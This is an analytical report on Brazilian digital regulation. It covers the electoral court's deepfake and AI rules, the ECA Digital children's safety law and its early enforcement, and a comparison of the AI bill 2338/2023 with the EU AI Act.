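Restricting the ANPD in this way addresses the fear of a "ministry of truth" better than Silva's text did. Macia (2026) reported in *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais por descumprimento de decretos* that the agency opened a complaints channel in October and said it would normally handle complaints in bulk.

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, welcomed the appeal procedures, the duty to explain each decision to the post's author as well as the person who complained, and the instruction to consider satire and criticism before removing a post. It had two serious objections:

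- **Reports to the authorities.** Platforms must report content linked to crimes, with data that identifies the user, apparently without a court order. The Supreme Court had not asked for this. It also sits badly with the Marco Civil, which requires a court order before the authorities can see logs.
- **Penalties.** Only a statute can create sanctions. The Marco Civil's penalties punish breaches of its privacy rules, and it is doubtful that they also cover failures to moderate content.

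If a court accepts the second objection, the ANPD could supervise the new system but not punish anyone under it. A lawsuit was already challenging the decrees in July. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* that an organisation called ABLE asked for the decrees to be suspended because the government had done no impact analysis. ABLE argued that the rules could favour the largest platforms and drive out small ones. Patricia Peck, a member of the ANPD's advisory council, told the Associated Press in a story on Newsday's site that without specific legislation Brazil was "taking a side road".

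### AI and deepfakes in elections

The electoral court (TSE) moved away from Article 19 well before the Supreme Court did. The TSE made the change in *Resolução nº 23.732*, which it adopted on 27 February 2024 for that year's municipal elections.

The 2024 rules required campaigns to label material made with AI and barred chatbots that pretend to be a candidate. They also banned deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's voice or image to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person agreed, so candidates may not use deepfakes of themselves to help their own campaigns. Politicians can lose their candidacy or office for a serious breach. Platforms became jointly liable if they did not immediately remove certain content during the campaign, including unlabelled AI material. The Supreme Court later exempted electoral law from its own rules on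 platform liability, which left the 2024 rules in place.

Courts did apply the ban. In a case recorded in the database Election Judgments, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza posted an AI-altered video on TikTok in 2024. The TSE treated the ban as objective, meaning that using the banned technique is itself the offence, and held that a fine was due.

For the general election of October 2026, the court added a blackout period in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody could publish or share new AI-made or AI-altered content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label, according to O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). The reason is that a false video released on the eve of a vote can influence voters before a judge can read the complaint. *Electoral Court approves restrictions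 on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the justices approved the rule unanimously.

Applying the general deepfake ban was harder. On 11 August, five days before official campaigning began, the justices were still planning a closed meeting to agree on criteria, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026). By 1 September they were judging the question in open cases, and more than 50 others could depend on the answer, according to the same newspaper's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The disputed material included videos that simulated endorsements and reports of polls that did not exist. More than two years after adopting the ban, the court had not fixed its limits, and candidates were already campaigning under it.

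Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) describes a study that found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020 and a 356% rise in 2026. These figures are good evidence that parties and candidates use the rules, but weaker evidence of how common deepfakes were, since the number of decisions also grows when campaigns learn that suing works.

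In the election's biggest platform dispute, Lula's supporters accused Meta of restricting left-wing accounts, including his. Dias (2026), in *Lula’s Win Signals Fight to Regulate Social Media Will Escalate in Brazil*, reports that CTRL+Z, a campaign group she co-directs, collected more than 1,200 complaints, most of them from the left. The complainants were not a random sample, so the number can't show bias. Meta blamed technical failures and denied interfering. The TSE barred the company from treating the candidates differently and threatened a fine of R$1 million a day, twenty times the daily fine the ANPD threatened in the AI training case.

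### Rules made by judges

The TSE was faster than Congress, as judges are usually said to be, but the Supreme Court was not. The TSE opened public hearings on its 2026 rules on 3 February and adopted them on 2 March. The Supreme Court took eight years to decide the Article 19 cases and another year to clarify them.

The stronger argument for courts is that they can enforce their decisions. Moraes could block X the day after his deadline passed, and the TSE can remove a candidate. A new agency would need years to acquire that kind of authority. Courts also can't avoid a question indefinitely, the way the Chamber avoided Bill 2630, because they have to rule once somebody has sued.

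Consultation is weaker, but how much weaker depends on the court. The Supreme Court held a public hearing, where the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 (2025) spoke. But participants argued about whether the old rule was constitutional and never saw a draft of the new ones, which the justices negotiated among themselves. The TSE's process was closer to the Marco Civil consultation. Its *Contribuições SRE* sets the existing rule, the draft and the public's suggestions side by side over 232 pages, with reasons and the rapporteur's decision. One contributor's request for an urgent public campaign on how to recognise deepfakes was marked "not accepted". Civil society groups had more success with a ban on paying people to post political content on their own profiles, according to ARTIGO 19 (2026).

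Judge-made rules have uncertain limits because a court decides cases and has no staff to write a code. The Supreme Court set a closed list of crimes and a 60-day deadline for compliance, details a legislature normally settles, but it set no deadlines for removing a post. Companies had to apply the duty of care from mid-August, just as the election campaign began, and the easiest way to avoid liability was to delete more posts.

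Dependence on a few people is the most serious weakness. Moraes ordered companies to take down criticism of a pending bill in 2023 and blocked X in 2024, acting first and alone both times. Had he been wrong, the companies could have appealed only to his own colleagues. More justices backed the Article 19 ruling, but three changed votes would reverse it, and Nunes Marques, who dissented from it, was the rapporteur of the 2026 electoral rules.

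### After the 2026 election

Platforms benefited from the bill stalling while Article 19 protected them. Since the ruling in June 2025, the delay has left the court's stricter rules in force, so companies have more reason to want a statute, as long as it is milder.

Lula won the run-off on 25 October 2026 by 51.79% to 48.21%. His opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, refused to concede and asked for an annulment, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). In his victory speech, Lula complained of outside interference through digital platforms, "which we are going to have to regulate". Morales (2026) noted in *Lula Vows to Regulate Social Media Giants* that there was no bill and no date. Voters had also elected a more conservative Congress, with the largest far-right group in its history.

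By early December the Chamber had passed a government bill on competition in digital markets. Diário do Nordeste's *O que está em jogo no avanço das regras para big techs* (2026) describes competition as one of two pillars of platform regulation, along with transparency and responsibility for content. On the second pillar, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, had promised a vote by mid-November on a bill about social networks in elections. He left it to a working group that never met, and the bill will probably wait until 2027, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026).

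## The children's online safety law: a statute that passed quickly

In October 2022 Alessandro Vieira, the senator who had introduced the failed Bill 2630, introduced Bill 2628, an internet bill that dealt only with children. It became Law 15,211 in September 2025. Brazilians call it ECA Digital, after the 1990 Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA, its Portuguese initials).

### Three years, then three weeks

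A Senate committee approved the bill in November 2024 and sent it to the Chamber, where it moved slowly. On 6 August 2025 a YouTuber known as Felca published a video about the sexualised exposure of children online. He accused particular influencers of making money from it and argued that recommendation systems lead viewers from one such post to the next. Tens of millions of people watched the video within days.

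The Chamber amended the bill and passed it on 20 August, which sent it back to the Senate. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2628, de 2022 (Substitutivo da Câmara dos Deputados)* (2025) records that the Senate received it on 25 August, along with a request for urgency from party leaders. The Senate approved the bill two days later. Neither house took a roll call, so there are no vote totals. President Lula signed it on 17 September and cut the time companies had to prepare from the year Congress had given them to six months.

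### What companies must do

The law, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), applies to any digital product or service aimed at children in Brazil, or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is based. Likely use depends on how attractive the service is to minors, how easily they can reach it, and how much risk it poses to their privacy, safety or development. The law can cover apps, games, operating systems and app stores.

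The main duties are:

- **Age checks.** Services with pornography or other content barred to under-18s must verify age at each access, and cannot simply ask users to state their age. App stores and operating systems must estimate users' ages and let apps receive an age signal.
- **Parental tools.** Parents must be able to limit time and purchases, and see which adults their child communicates with. Children up to 16 must have accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's.
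- **Design.** The most protective privacy settings must be the default. Companies must also avoid features that encourage compulsive use, and games that minors are likely to play cannot sell loot boxes, which are paid packages with random contents.
- **Advertising.** Companies cannot profile minors to target advertising at them. Nor can they pay for or boost posts that show minors in an erotic way, which was close to the complaint in Felca's video.
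- **Removal.** Companies must remove apparent sexual abuse, kidnapping and grooming content that they detect, and report it to the authorities. They must also remove other content that violates children's rights once a victim, a victim's representative, prosecutors or a children's rights organisation notifies them, without a court order.
- **Reports.** Services with more than a million registered minors in Brazil must publish a report every six months. Researchers and journalists must get free access to data on how products affect children.

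Every company covered must also keep a legal representative in Brazil. The Supreme Court had imposed the same duty on platforms that June.

The removal rule offers some protection against abuse by requiring complainants to identify themselves and the exact content, exempting journalism, and letting the person who posted the material appeal. But the list of harmful subjects is long, and includes harassment and encouragement of self-diagnosis. A platform that fears a fine may also remove frank discussions of mental health that Congress did not mean to target.

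The maximum fine is unclear. Article 35 allows fines of up to 10% of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil or, if it has no revenue there, R$10 to R$1,000 per registered user, "limited, in total," to R$50 million per infraction. The limit could apply to both formulas or only to the second. Depending on the reading, the maximum for a company with R$10 billion of Brazilian revenue is either R$50 million or R$1 billion.

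Only a court can impose a suspension or ban as a penalty. The law names the companies that must carry out a block, including internet providers and the services that translate domain names into addresses. The judges who blocked WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016 had no clause this explicit.

### Chatbots and companion apps

The law was not written with chatbots in mind and mentions artificial intelligence only once, in the article on parental tools. That article calls for regular expert review of AI tools and a way to disable functions that are not essential to the service. On a plain reading, parents could switch off an AI assistant inside a messaging app.

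Chatbots still fit the general definition, since they are software that a company supplies online at a user's request. Teenagers find them attractive and easy to use. Companies must reduce the risk of content that encourages self-harm, suicide or the use of addictive substances "by means of instructions or guidance", a description that fits harmful chatbot answers fairly well. The ban on relying on self-declared age also applies to companion apps that offer pornographic material, although the law does not specify whether text-only sexual conversation counts.

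Other duties fit chatbots poorly. The notice-and-removal procedure is designed for published posts, but a chatbot writes a private answer that may never appear again. The rules for social networks are designed for users who are connected to one another.

Regulators have begun to apply the law to AI. In July 2026 the Justice Ministry's digital rights secretariat recommended a formal investigation of AI toys (Araújo, 2026, *Brinquedos com IA podem coletar dados sensíveis e influenciar comportamento infantil*). In September the government targeted 13 "AI boyfriend" and companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika, over weak age checks, sexualised content and data collection (Franco, 2026, *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores*). The government was pursuing particular products while the regulator was still gathering expertise on AI. In July the ANPD was hiring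 consultants for studies on AI, child protection and digital advertising (TeleSíntese, 2026, *ANPD seleciona consultores para estudos sobre IA e ECA Digital*).

In October, the ANPD issued a guide on who must comply. It covers social networks, messaging, games, video, app stores, operating systems and online shopping (Mozelli, 2026, *Nem apps para adultos escapam*). Even apps meant for adults have duties under it, which matters for companion apps whose terms of use exclude minors.

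### Foreign and local sources

| Rule | Closest model | What Brazil did differently |
|---|---|---|
| Covers services minors are "likely" to use | UK children's code, in force since 2020 | Put the test in a statute that goes well beyond personal data |
| Most protective settings by default | UK children's code | Little |
| No advertising based on profiling minors | EU Digital Services Act | Also banned emotional analysis and virtual reality for this purpose |
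| Age signals from app stores | Utah and Texas laws of 2025 | Included operating systems |
| Removal after a complaint | EU Digital Services Act | Let children's rights organisations trigger a duty to remove |
| Procedure for penalties | Brazil's 1990 statute | Applied it to technology companies |

The textual similarities in the table do not prove that the drafters copied each model. The case for British influence is the strongest, because the "likely to be accessed" test is distinctive and central to both texts. Alana (2026), a children's rights institute that campaigned for the law, also mentions General Comment 25, in which a UN committee explained how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies online.

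The law builds on existing Brazilian legislation. The 1990 statute supplies the definitions of a child (under 12) and an adolescent (12 to 17), and the principle of "full protection", which makes families, society and the state jointly responsible for children. *ECA Digital*, a booklet from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, says the new law complements that statute and also draws on the LGPD and the Marco Civil. Brazil did not adopt a ban like Australia's, which barred under-16s from major social networks in December 2025.

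### The first months in force

The law took effect on 17 March 2026. The next day Lula issued three decrees that set out detailed rules, restructured the ANPD and provided for a national centre to handle reports from companies (analysed in Data Privacy Brasil, 2026).

The ANPD chose a gradual start, which it explains in the ANPD's *Eca Digital (English)* (2026):

1. **From March 2026.** It published preliminary guidance on age checks and began monitoring app stores and operating systems. Apple, Google and Microsoft had until July to document their systems.
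2. **From August.** It planned to issue fuller guidance, extend monitoring to other sectors and give companies until November to adapt. New rules on inspections and penalties were to follow.
3. **From January 2027.** It will take enforcement action on age checks.

Starting with three companies suits a regulator with few staff, because so few firms control app stores and operating systems that a change at any of them reaches most phones and computers in the country. In June the ANPD also started monitoring 18 sites that receive 98% of Brazil's pornography traffic, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026).

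The ANPD opened a complaints channel on 1 June (Digital Policy Alert, *National Data Protection Authority launched complaints channel*, 2026). The first transparency reports were due on 17 September and generally covered the first half of the year (Trench Rossi Watanabe, *ANPD regulates Digital ECA transparency reports*, 2026). Officials had warned in April that strict enforcement would probably wait until 2027 (Santiago, *Brazil's ANPD unlikely to enforce ECA Digital violations until 2027*, 2026).

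The ANPD had reserved the right to act sooner where children faced a high risk, and on 12 August it ordered Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to suspend live video. A 13-year-old girl from Naviraí, in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul, had died by suicide on 22 July in a case that involved coercion on Discord. The company switched off its video features in Brazil on 17 August, the last day allowed, and kept text and audio running, according to Diário da Região's *Discord suspende lives para atender medidas determinadas pela ANPD* (2026).

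Discord called the suspension disproportionate and offered a compliance plan instead (Maffi, 2026, *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD*). A compliance plan had ended the order against Meta after two months in 2024, but the ANPD refused Discord's. In September it rejected screenshots as insufficient proof that the feature was off (Macia, 2026, *ANPD mantém suspensão das lives do Discord e cobra provas de bloqueio*). In November it dismissed the company's appeal, and the director in charge, Iagê Miola, rejected the argument that the order rested on an isolated episode (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *ANPD rejeita recurso do Discord e mantém suspensão de transmissões ao vivo*).

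In early December a court let Discord restore live video for adults if it strengthened its age checks (Meio & Mensagem's *Justiça libera parcialmente lives do Discord no Brasil* (2026)). By then adults had been without the feature for almost four months because of a danger to minors. The ANPD's order was still far narrower than blocking the whole service, and it got results within five days. It also raises a legal question, because the statute leaves it to judges to suspend a company's activities. The ANPD treated its order as a preventive measure against one feature, but a court could decide that a suspension lasting months is in effect a penalty.

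The TikTok fine, also from August, penalized earlier conduct under the LGPD, not the new law. But the ANPD approved TikTok's compliance plan only on condition that the company also meet the new age-check rules on schedule. People without an account can now use TikTok for only 12 hours and cannot watch livestreams.

### The dispute over age checks

A service cannot identify children without also checking adults. If it collects identity documents or face scans to do this, it creates a store of sensitive data that criminals can steal. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

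Under the law, companies can use age data only to check age, app stores must share as little of it as possible, and two articles forbid regulations that lead to mass surveillance. An app that receives an age signal learns the user's age range without seeing their identity document. This protects privacy well in apps, but it gives Apple, Google and Microsoft an even larger role in deciding who can use which apps. It does less to protect visitors to pornography sites, which must check age at every visit.

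The other worry is that the law could limit children's access to online services. Many Brazilian children share a phone or have parents who cannot manage account settings, and a teenager looking for help with abuse at home may have good reason not to involve a parent. The law partly addresses these problems. If no parent has an account, the service must lock the child's settings at the protective level, which implies that the child can keep using it. The parental tools listed in the law cover contacts, purchases and time, but not the content of messages. But a teenager still needs a parent's consent to download an app, and silence does not count as consent.

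Participants in a consultation summarised in the ANPD's *Nota Técnica 41* asked the agency to treat small community services differently from large social networks. Article 39 scales many duties to a company's size and its control over content, but it does not list the articles on age checks. For small services, the strongest basis for lighter age-check duties is a general instruction to the regulator to treat different services proportionately.

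It is still unclear whether age checks work. When Britain began similar checks for pornography in July 2025, demand for VPNs jumped, and Brazilian teenagers could also use them to avoid the checks. The ANPD's monitoring may eventually show how many minors the checks keep out, but its timetable is based on what companies install, which is easier to document.

### Why this bill passed

The video best explains the timing. The bill had been in Congress for almost three years, and both houses passed it within three weeks of Felca's accusations. But outrage alone doesn't explain why the bill passed, since the riots and school attacks of early 2023 also created pressure to pass Bill 2630, which failed after winning a fast-track vote.

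One difference is that few legislators wanted to be seen opposing child protection. Alana describes a rare alliance in a divided country and says that civil society had laid the groundwork from 2022 to 2025. The institute was part of that alliance, so its account is not neutral, but the quick votes without a roll call are consistent with it. Because of this preparation, a finished text was ready when the video appeared, much as the Marco Civil was ready when Snowden's disclosures came out. The AI bill had no comparable scandal to speed its passage through the same Chamber.

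The law protects only children, but it binds a very wide range of companies and includes risk management, transparency reports, researcher access and content removal without a court order. Its narrow scope therefore explains its quick passage less well than it might seem. Opponents had fought similar duties in Bill 2630. Limiting the new bill to children seems to have made those duties acceptable, because it was hard to present the bill as a way to police political speech. The Supreme Court's June ruling probably also helped, since platforms had already lost the general rule that let them wait for a court order.

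Of the possible reasons the law passed quickly, the existence of a regulator has the thinnest evidence. The law referred only to an autonomous authority, without naming the ANPD. On the day Lula signed it, he gave the ANPD the job by decree and turned it into a regulatory agency, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Circunstanciado*. The ANPD was a natural choice because it had made children's data an early priority for 2025 and 2026. Its existence spared Congress another fight over creating an agency, but it mattered more after the vote, when someone had to write guidance in six months. Questions remained even then about who was in charge. Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that by September 2026 technology companies feared the Justice Ministry was competing with the ANPD to set the rules for platforms.

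## What the AI bill says, and how it compares with the EU AI Act

Bill 2338/2023, the AI bill, would regulate artificial intelligence across the economy, whereas the children's online safety law mentions it once. A commission of jurists wrote the first draft in 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as a bill in May 2023. *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memo on that version, calls it "largely inspired by European legislation".

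The Senate approved a revised text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record. On 1 October 2026 the Chamber was still discussing it, with 37 other proposals attached, as Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported. The Senate's text is therefore the latest version either house has passed.

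### Scope and rights

The approved text (Brazil's National Congress, 2024) has 80 articles. It defines an AI system in almost the same way as the EU AI Act, as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Article 1 of the bill exempts private non-commercial use, research and testing before a product reaches the market, services that only store or carry data, and systems built and used solely for national defence. The EU AI Act also exempts national security uses, so a Brazilian intelligence agency would find it harder to claim an exemption than a European one.

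The rights of affected people come next, before any of the rules on risk. Some apply to every AI system (Article 5). People can know that they are dealing with AI, they keep their data protection rights, and they can have discriminatory biases corrected. People affected by a high-risk system also have three stronger rights (Article 6):

- an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction
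- the right to challenge it and ask for a review
- human review, "taking into account the context, risk and state of the art"

The bill would thus restore, for high-risk systems, the human review that the LGPD lost in 2019. But trade secrets limit the explanation, and the regulator will set the deadlines later. Article 8 requires human supervision of high-risk systems, except where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company could try to use the same argument against a request for human review, since Article 6 refers to context and technology.

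People can enforce these rights before the regulator or in court, individually or as a group (Article 11). Group lawsuits matter because few people would sue over a single unexplained decision.

The EU AI Act gives affected people much less. Under Article 86, reproduced in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can get an explanation of a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An opinion on the website of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that even this right may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR.

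### Banned uses

Article 13 bans AI systems that induce people to harm themselves or others, that exploit their vulnerabilities to that end, or that produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans social scoring by public authorities, but only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate". The EU's ban on social scoring also covers companies.

Two of the bans conflict with other parts of the text. Article 13 bans autonomous weapons, and the EU Act does not, but Article 1 excludes systems used only for national defence. The ban would therefore apply mainly to the police and private security companies.

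The bill also bans systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to assess their risk of committing a crime. But Article 14 allows, as high-risk, systems that help administrative authorities predict offences by profiling people. The EU Act avoids this conflict by banning such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Brazilian bill omits "solely", so a court or regulator would have to decide which article prevails.

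Live facial recognition in public places is the most contested ban, because of its exceptions. Police could use it:

- in a criminal investigation, with a judge's prior approval, if other evidence is unavailable
- to find victims and missing people, or when someone's life or physical safety faces a serious and imminent threat
- to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they tell a judge immediately
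- to recapture fugitives and enforce arrest warrants

The EU allows remote facial recognition for fewer purposes than the Brazilian bill does. Police in the EU can use it to look for a suspect only if the crime is on a list of serious offences and carries at least four years in prison. The Brazilian bill's exception for arrest warrants has no such threshold, and a camera network that looks for anyone with an outstanding warrant has to scan everybody who passes. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) write in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024.

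### The high-risk list and who controls it

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including hiring and firing, school admissions, access to essential services, emergency calls, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, some police and court work, emotion recognition and border control. A system does not count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision.

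Several entries apply only under further conditions. Software that controls a water supply, for example, is covered only if it is decisive for the outcome and poses a significant risk both of harming people's safety and of interrupting services "in an illicit or abusive manner". This makes classification hard, because a company would have to predict whether a future failure would be unlawful.

Regulators can add uses to the list, but only after public participation and an analysis of the likely effects. The regulator for each sector, such as the Central Bank for finance or Anvisa for health products, decides how the list applies in its field, and the ANPD publishes the combined list (Article 16). In the EU, the European Commission can amend a single list for all member states. Brazil's sector regulators know the industries they make these decisions for, but may also have close ties to them.

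Social media algorithms are not on the list, which caused controversy, according to the company blog Brownpipe. Under Article 77, only a separate law can regulate the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Congress had already failed to pass such a law, Bill 2630.

### Assessments, general-purpose models and liability

Companies do not have to assess how risky a system is before selling or using it (Article 12), but an assessment may reduce a later penalty. The regulator can also reclassify a system.

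The bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems (Articles 25 to 28). Before launch, the developer or the organisation that puts the system into use must examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights and describe how it will reduce the risks. It must update the assessment over the system's life and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets. The EU requires a similar assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems.

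Articles 29 to 33 set separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for generative systems. Developers of both must carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for other AI systems. A developer whose assessment finds "systemic risk" must document its tests and the risks it could not remove, use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data and write instructions for companies that build on the model. These duties also apply to open-source models, though the ANPD can simplify or waive them.

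The bill leaves civil liability mostly unchanged. The consumer code covers harm to consumers and generally holds companies liable without proof of fault. The civil code covers most other cases and usually requires fault. The bill adds Article 37, which shifts the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in a weak position or the system's workings make the case too hard to prove. The EU AI Act has no liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but the EU's revised product liability rules cover software.

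### Supervision and fines

The bill creates a network of regulators, the SIA. The ANPD coordinates it, and the sector regulators enforce the law in their own industries. The ANPD also issues general rules and directly supervises any business that has no regulator of its own (Article 47), which would probably include most chatbot companies.

Article 45 only "authorises" the government to set up this system. The drafters probably chose the word to avoid the constitutional problem that led Temer to veto the first ANPD in 2018. The government would have two years to give the ANPD the resources for the job (Article 74).

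The bill has the same maximum fine as the LGPD, 2% of revenue in Brazil up to R$50 million per violation (Article 50). The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. The hypothetical retailer described earlier, whose group has a worldwide turnover of R$100 billion, could be fined up to R$7 billion in the EU, 140 times the Brazilian limit.

The regulator's other powers matter more. It can suspend the development, supply or operation of a system and order preventive measures before a case ends. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses a banned system faces at least a fine and, for companies, a suspension of activities.

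Most of the law would take effect two years after publication. The bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the copyright payments would start after 180 days (Article 80). But the article on sanctions would take effect only after the full two years, so for about 18 months the regulator could not fine anyone under this law for breaking a ban.

### The two laws side by side

| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's AI bill | Brazil's choice |
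|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine-based system that infers outputs | Nearly the same | Copied |
| Foreign companies | Covered if they sell in the EU or people there use the output | No explicit rule | Adapted, weaker |
| Rights of affected people | Explanation of some high-risk decisions | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Local, stronger |
| Banned uses | Include social scoring by companies and scraping faces to build databases | Include autonomous weapons | Adapted |
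| High-risk list | One list, plus AI in regulated products | Twelve uses, which sector regulators refine | Adapted |
| Checks before sale | Compulsory conformity assessment | Optional certification | Adapted, weaker |
| Impact assessment | Some users of high-risk systems | All high-risk systems | Adapted, wider |
| General-purpose models | Documentation for most, testing for the most capable | Mostly documentation | Adapted, weaker |
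| Liability | Left to other laws | Existing codes, with an easier burden of proof | Local |
| Supervision | National authorities and a central AI Office | ANPD and sector regulators | Adapted |
| Copyright | Respect for opt-outs, summary of training data | Opt-out, summary and payment | Local |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | R$50 million per violation | Taken from the LGPD |

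Brazil's bill borrows Europe's risk categories but follows a different model. The EU Act is largely a product-safety law. Its first article lists improving the EU's internal market as a purpose, alongside protecting health, safety and rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up version of the act). It defines CE marking, product recalls and "notified bodies", the outside organisations that check products. The developer of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it, much as a lift manufacturer must.

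The Brazilian bill is closer to data protection and consumer law than the EU AI Act is. It defines an "affected person or group" and gives them claims against whoever built or used the system. Most of the checking happens after a decision has hurt someone and depends on that person knowing and using their rights.

Comparing the bill only with the EU AI Act makes Brazil look more generous than it is, because Article 22 of the GDPR already gives Europeans a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. Brazilians would get that right only from the AI bill. The bill also has no real equivalent to the EU's safety checks. A right to an explanation doesn't help a job applicant who never learns that a hiring program rejected her, but testing the program before it went on sale might have.

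### What changed in Europe

The EU has meanwhile postponed the part of its law that Brazil's drafters studied most closely. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out the new dates:

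| EU rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

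The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready, so companies could not know how to show that they complied. The Brazilian bill may run into the same problem, since it leaves the content of explanations, the form of impact assessments and the details of the high-risk list to later regulations. If Congress had passed the bill and the government had published it on 1 January 2027, most of it would have taken effect at the very end of 2028, more than a year after the European rules on hiring and credit.

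The Brazilian Senate's 2024 text banned AI systems that make or facilitate child sexual abuse material, and required developers to take measures against such use. The EU added its own explicit ban in 2026. There is no sign that the EU copied Brazil, and its ban also protects adults, which Brazil's Article 13 does not explicitly do. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the ban as a balance to the simplified rules.

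### One loan application in Lisbon and São Paulo

Suppose the EU's high-risk rules and the Brazilian bill are fully in force, and a Brazilian applies for the same loan at banks in Lisbon and São Paulo. Both banks use an AI credit score, and both reject her.

In Lisbon, a bank's credit-scoring system would clearly be high-risk. The EU's high-risk list, reproduced on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, such a system is high-risk whatever other functions it has. The developer must therefore manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, pass a conformity assessment and register the system before selling it. The bank must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants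 that the bank is using it.

After the rejection she can ask the bank how the score contributed to the decision. She can also use the GDPR to ask for a person to reconsider it. This right can apply even if a bank employee made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

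In São Paulo the first question is whether the system is high-risk. The Senate's list covers systems that decide who gets private and public services "considered essential", but it doesn't name credit scoring, so the parties would have to argue over whether a loan is an essential service. Her lawyer could point out that the EU lists credit under essential services, and the bank's lawyer could answer that the original 2023 bill named credit scoring separately and the Senate took it out.

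The Central Bank would probably decide this, because each sector regulator decides how the list applies in its industry. The bank was one of the bodies behind the 2019 veto of human review.

1. **If credit scoring is high-risk,** she can demand a free explanation, challenge the result and ask for a person to review it. The developer or the bank must have published the conclusions of an impact assessment. Together these give her slightly more than she has in Lisbon, because she has a claim to human review even if a person signed the rejection.
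2. **If it isn't,** the AI bill gives her the right to know that the bank used AI and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. For a review she must go back to Article 20 of the LGPD, under which another program can do it.

Either way, she can sue under the consumer code, which Brazilian courts apply to banks, and the judge can make the bank prove that its score was sound. This helps her considerably if the bank discriminated, and less if the score was lawful but wrong about her, since banks don't have to lend to anyone.

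Because one entry is missing from its list, the bill's main rights do not cover the most familiar kind of automated decision in Brazil. The Chamber could fix this by copying that entry from the EU's list.

### Paying for training data

The copyright chapter (Articles 62 to 66) is the part of the bill with the least European precedent. Developers train models on very large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and the bill deals with this in four steps:

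1. The developer publishes a summary of the protected works it used, subject to trade secrets.
2. Universities, libraries, museums and similar institutions can mine works for non-commercial research if they obtained them lawfully. The exception does not apply to institutions with ties to a company that sells AI.
3. In all other cases, authors and other rights holders can forbid the use of their work.
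4. If a developer does use protected works, it must pay. Rights holders can negotiate one by one or through collective bodies, and can also choose to license their work for free.

The bill doesn't set a price, but the payment must be reasonable and reflect the developer's size and how much the model's output competes with the original works. A small company that trained a medical tool on a newspaper's articles should owe much less than a large one whose chatbot summarises that newspaper's stories for readers.

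Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone can mine works they have lawful access to, including for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. European authors can opt out and then bargain over a licence, but EU law provides no payment to those who don't opt out, whereas Brazil's bill would.

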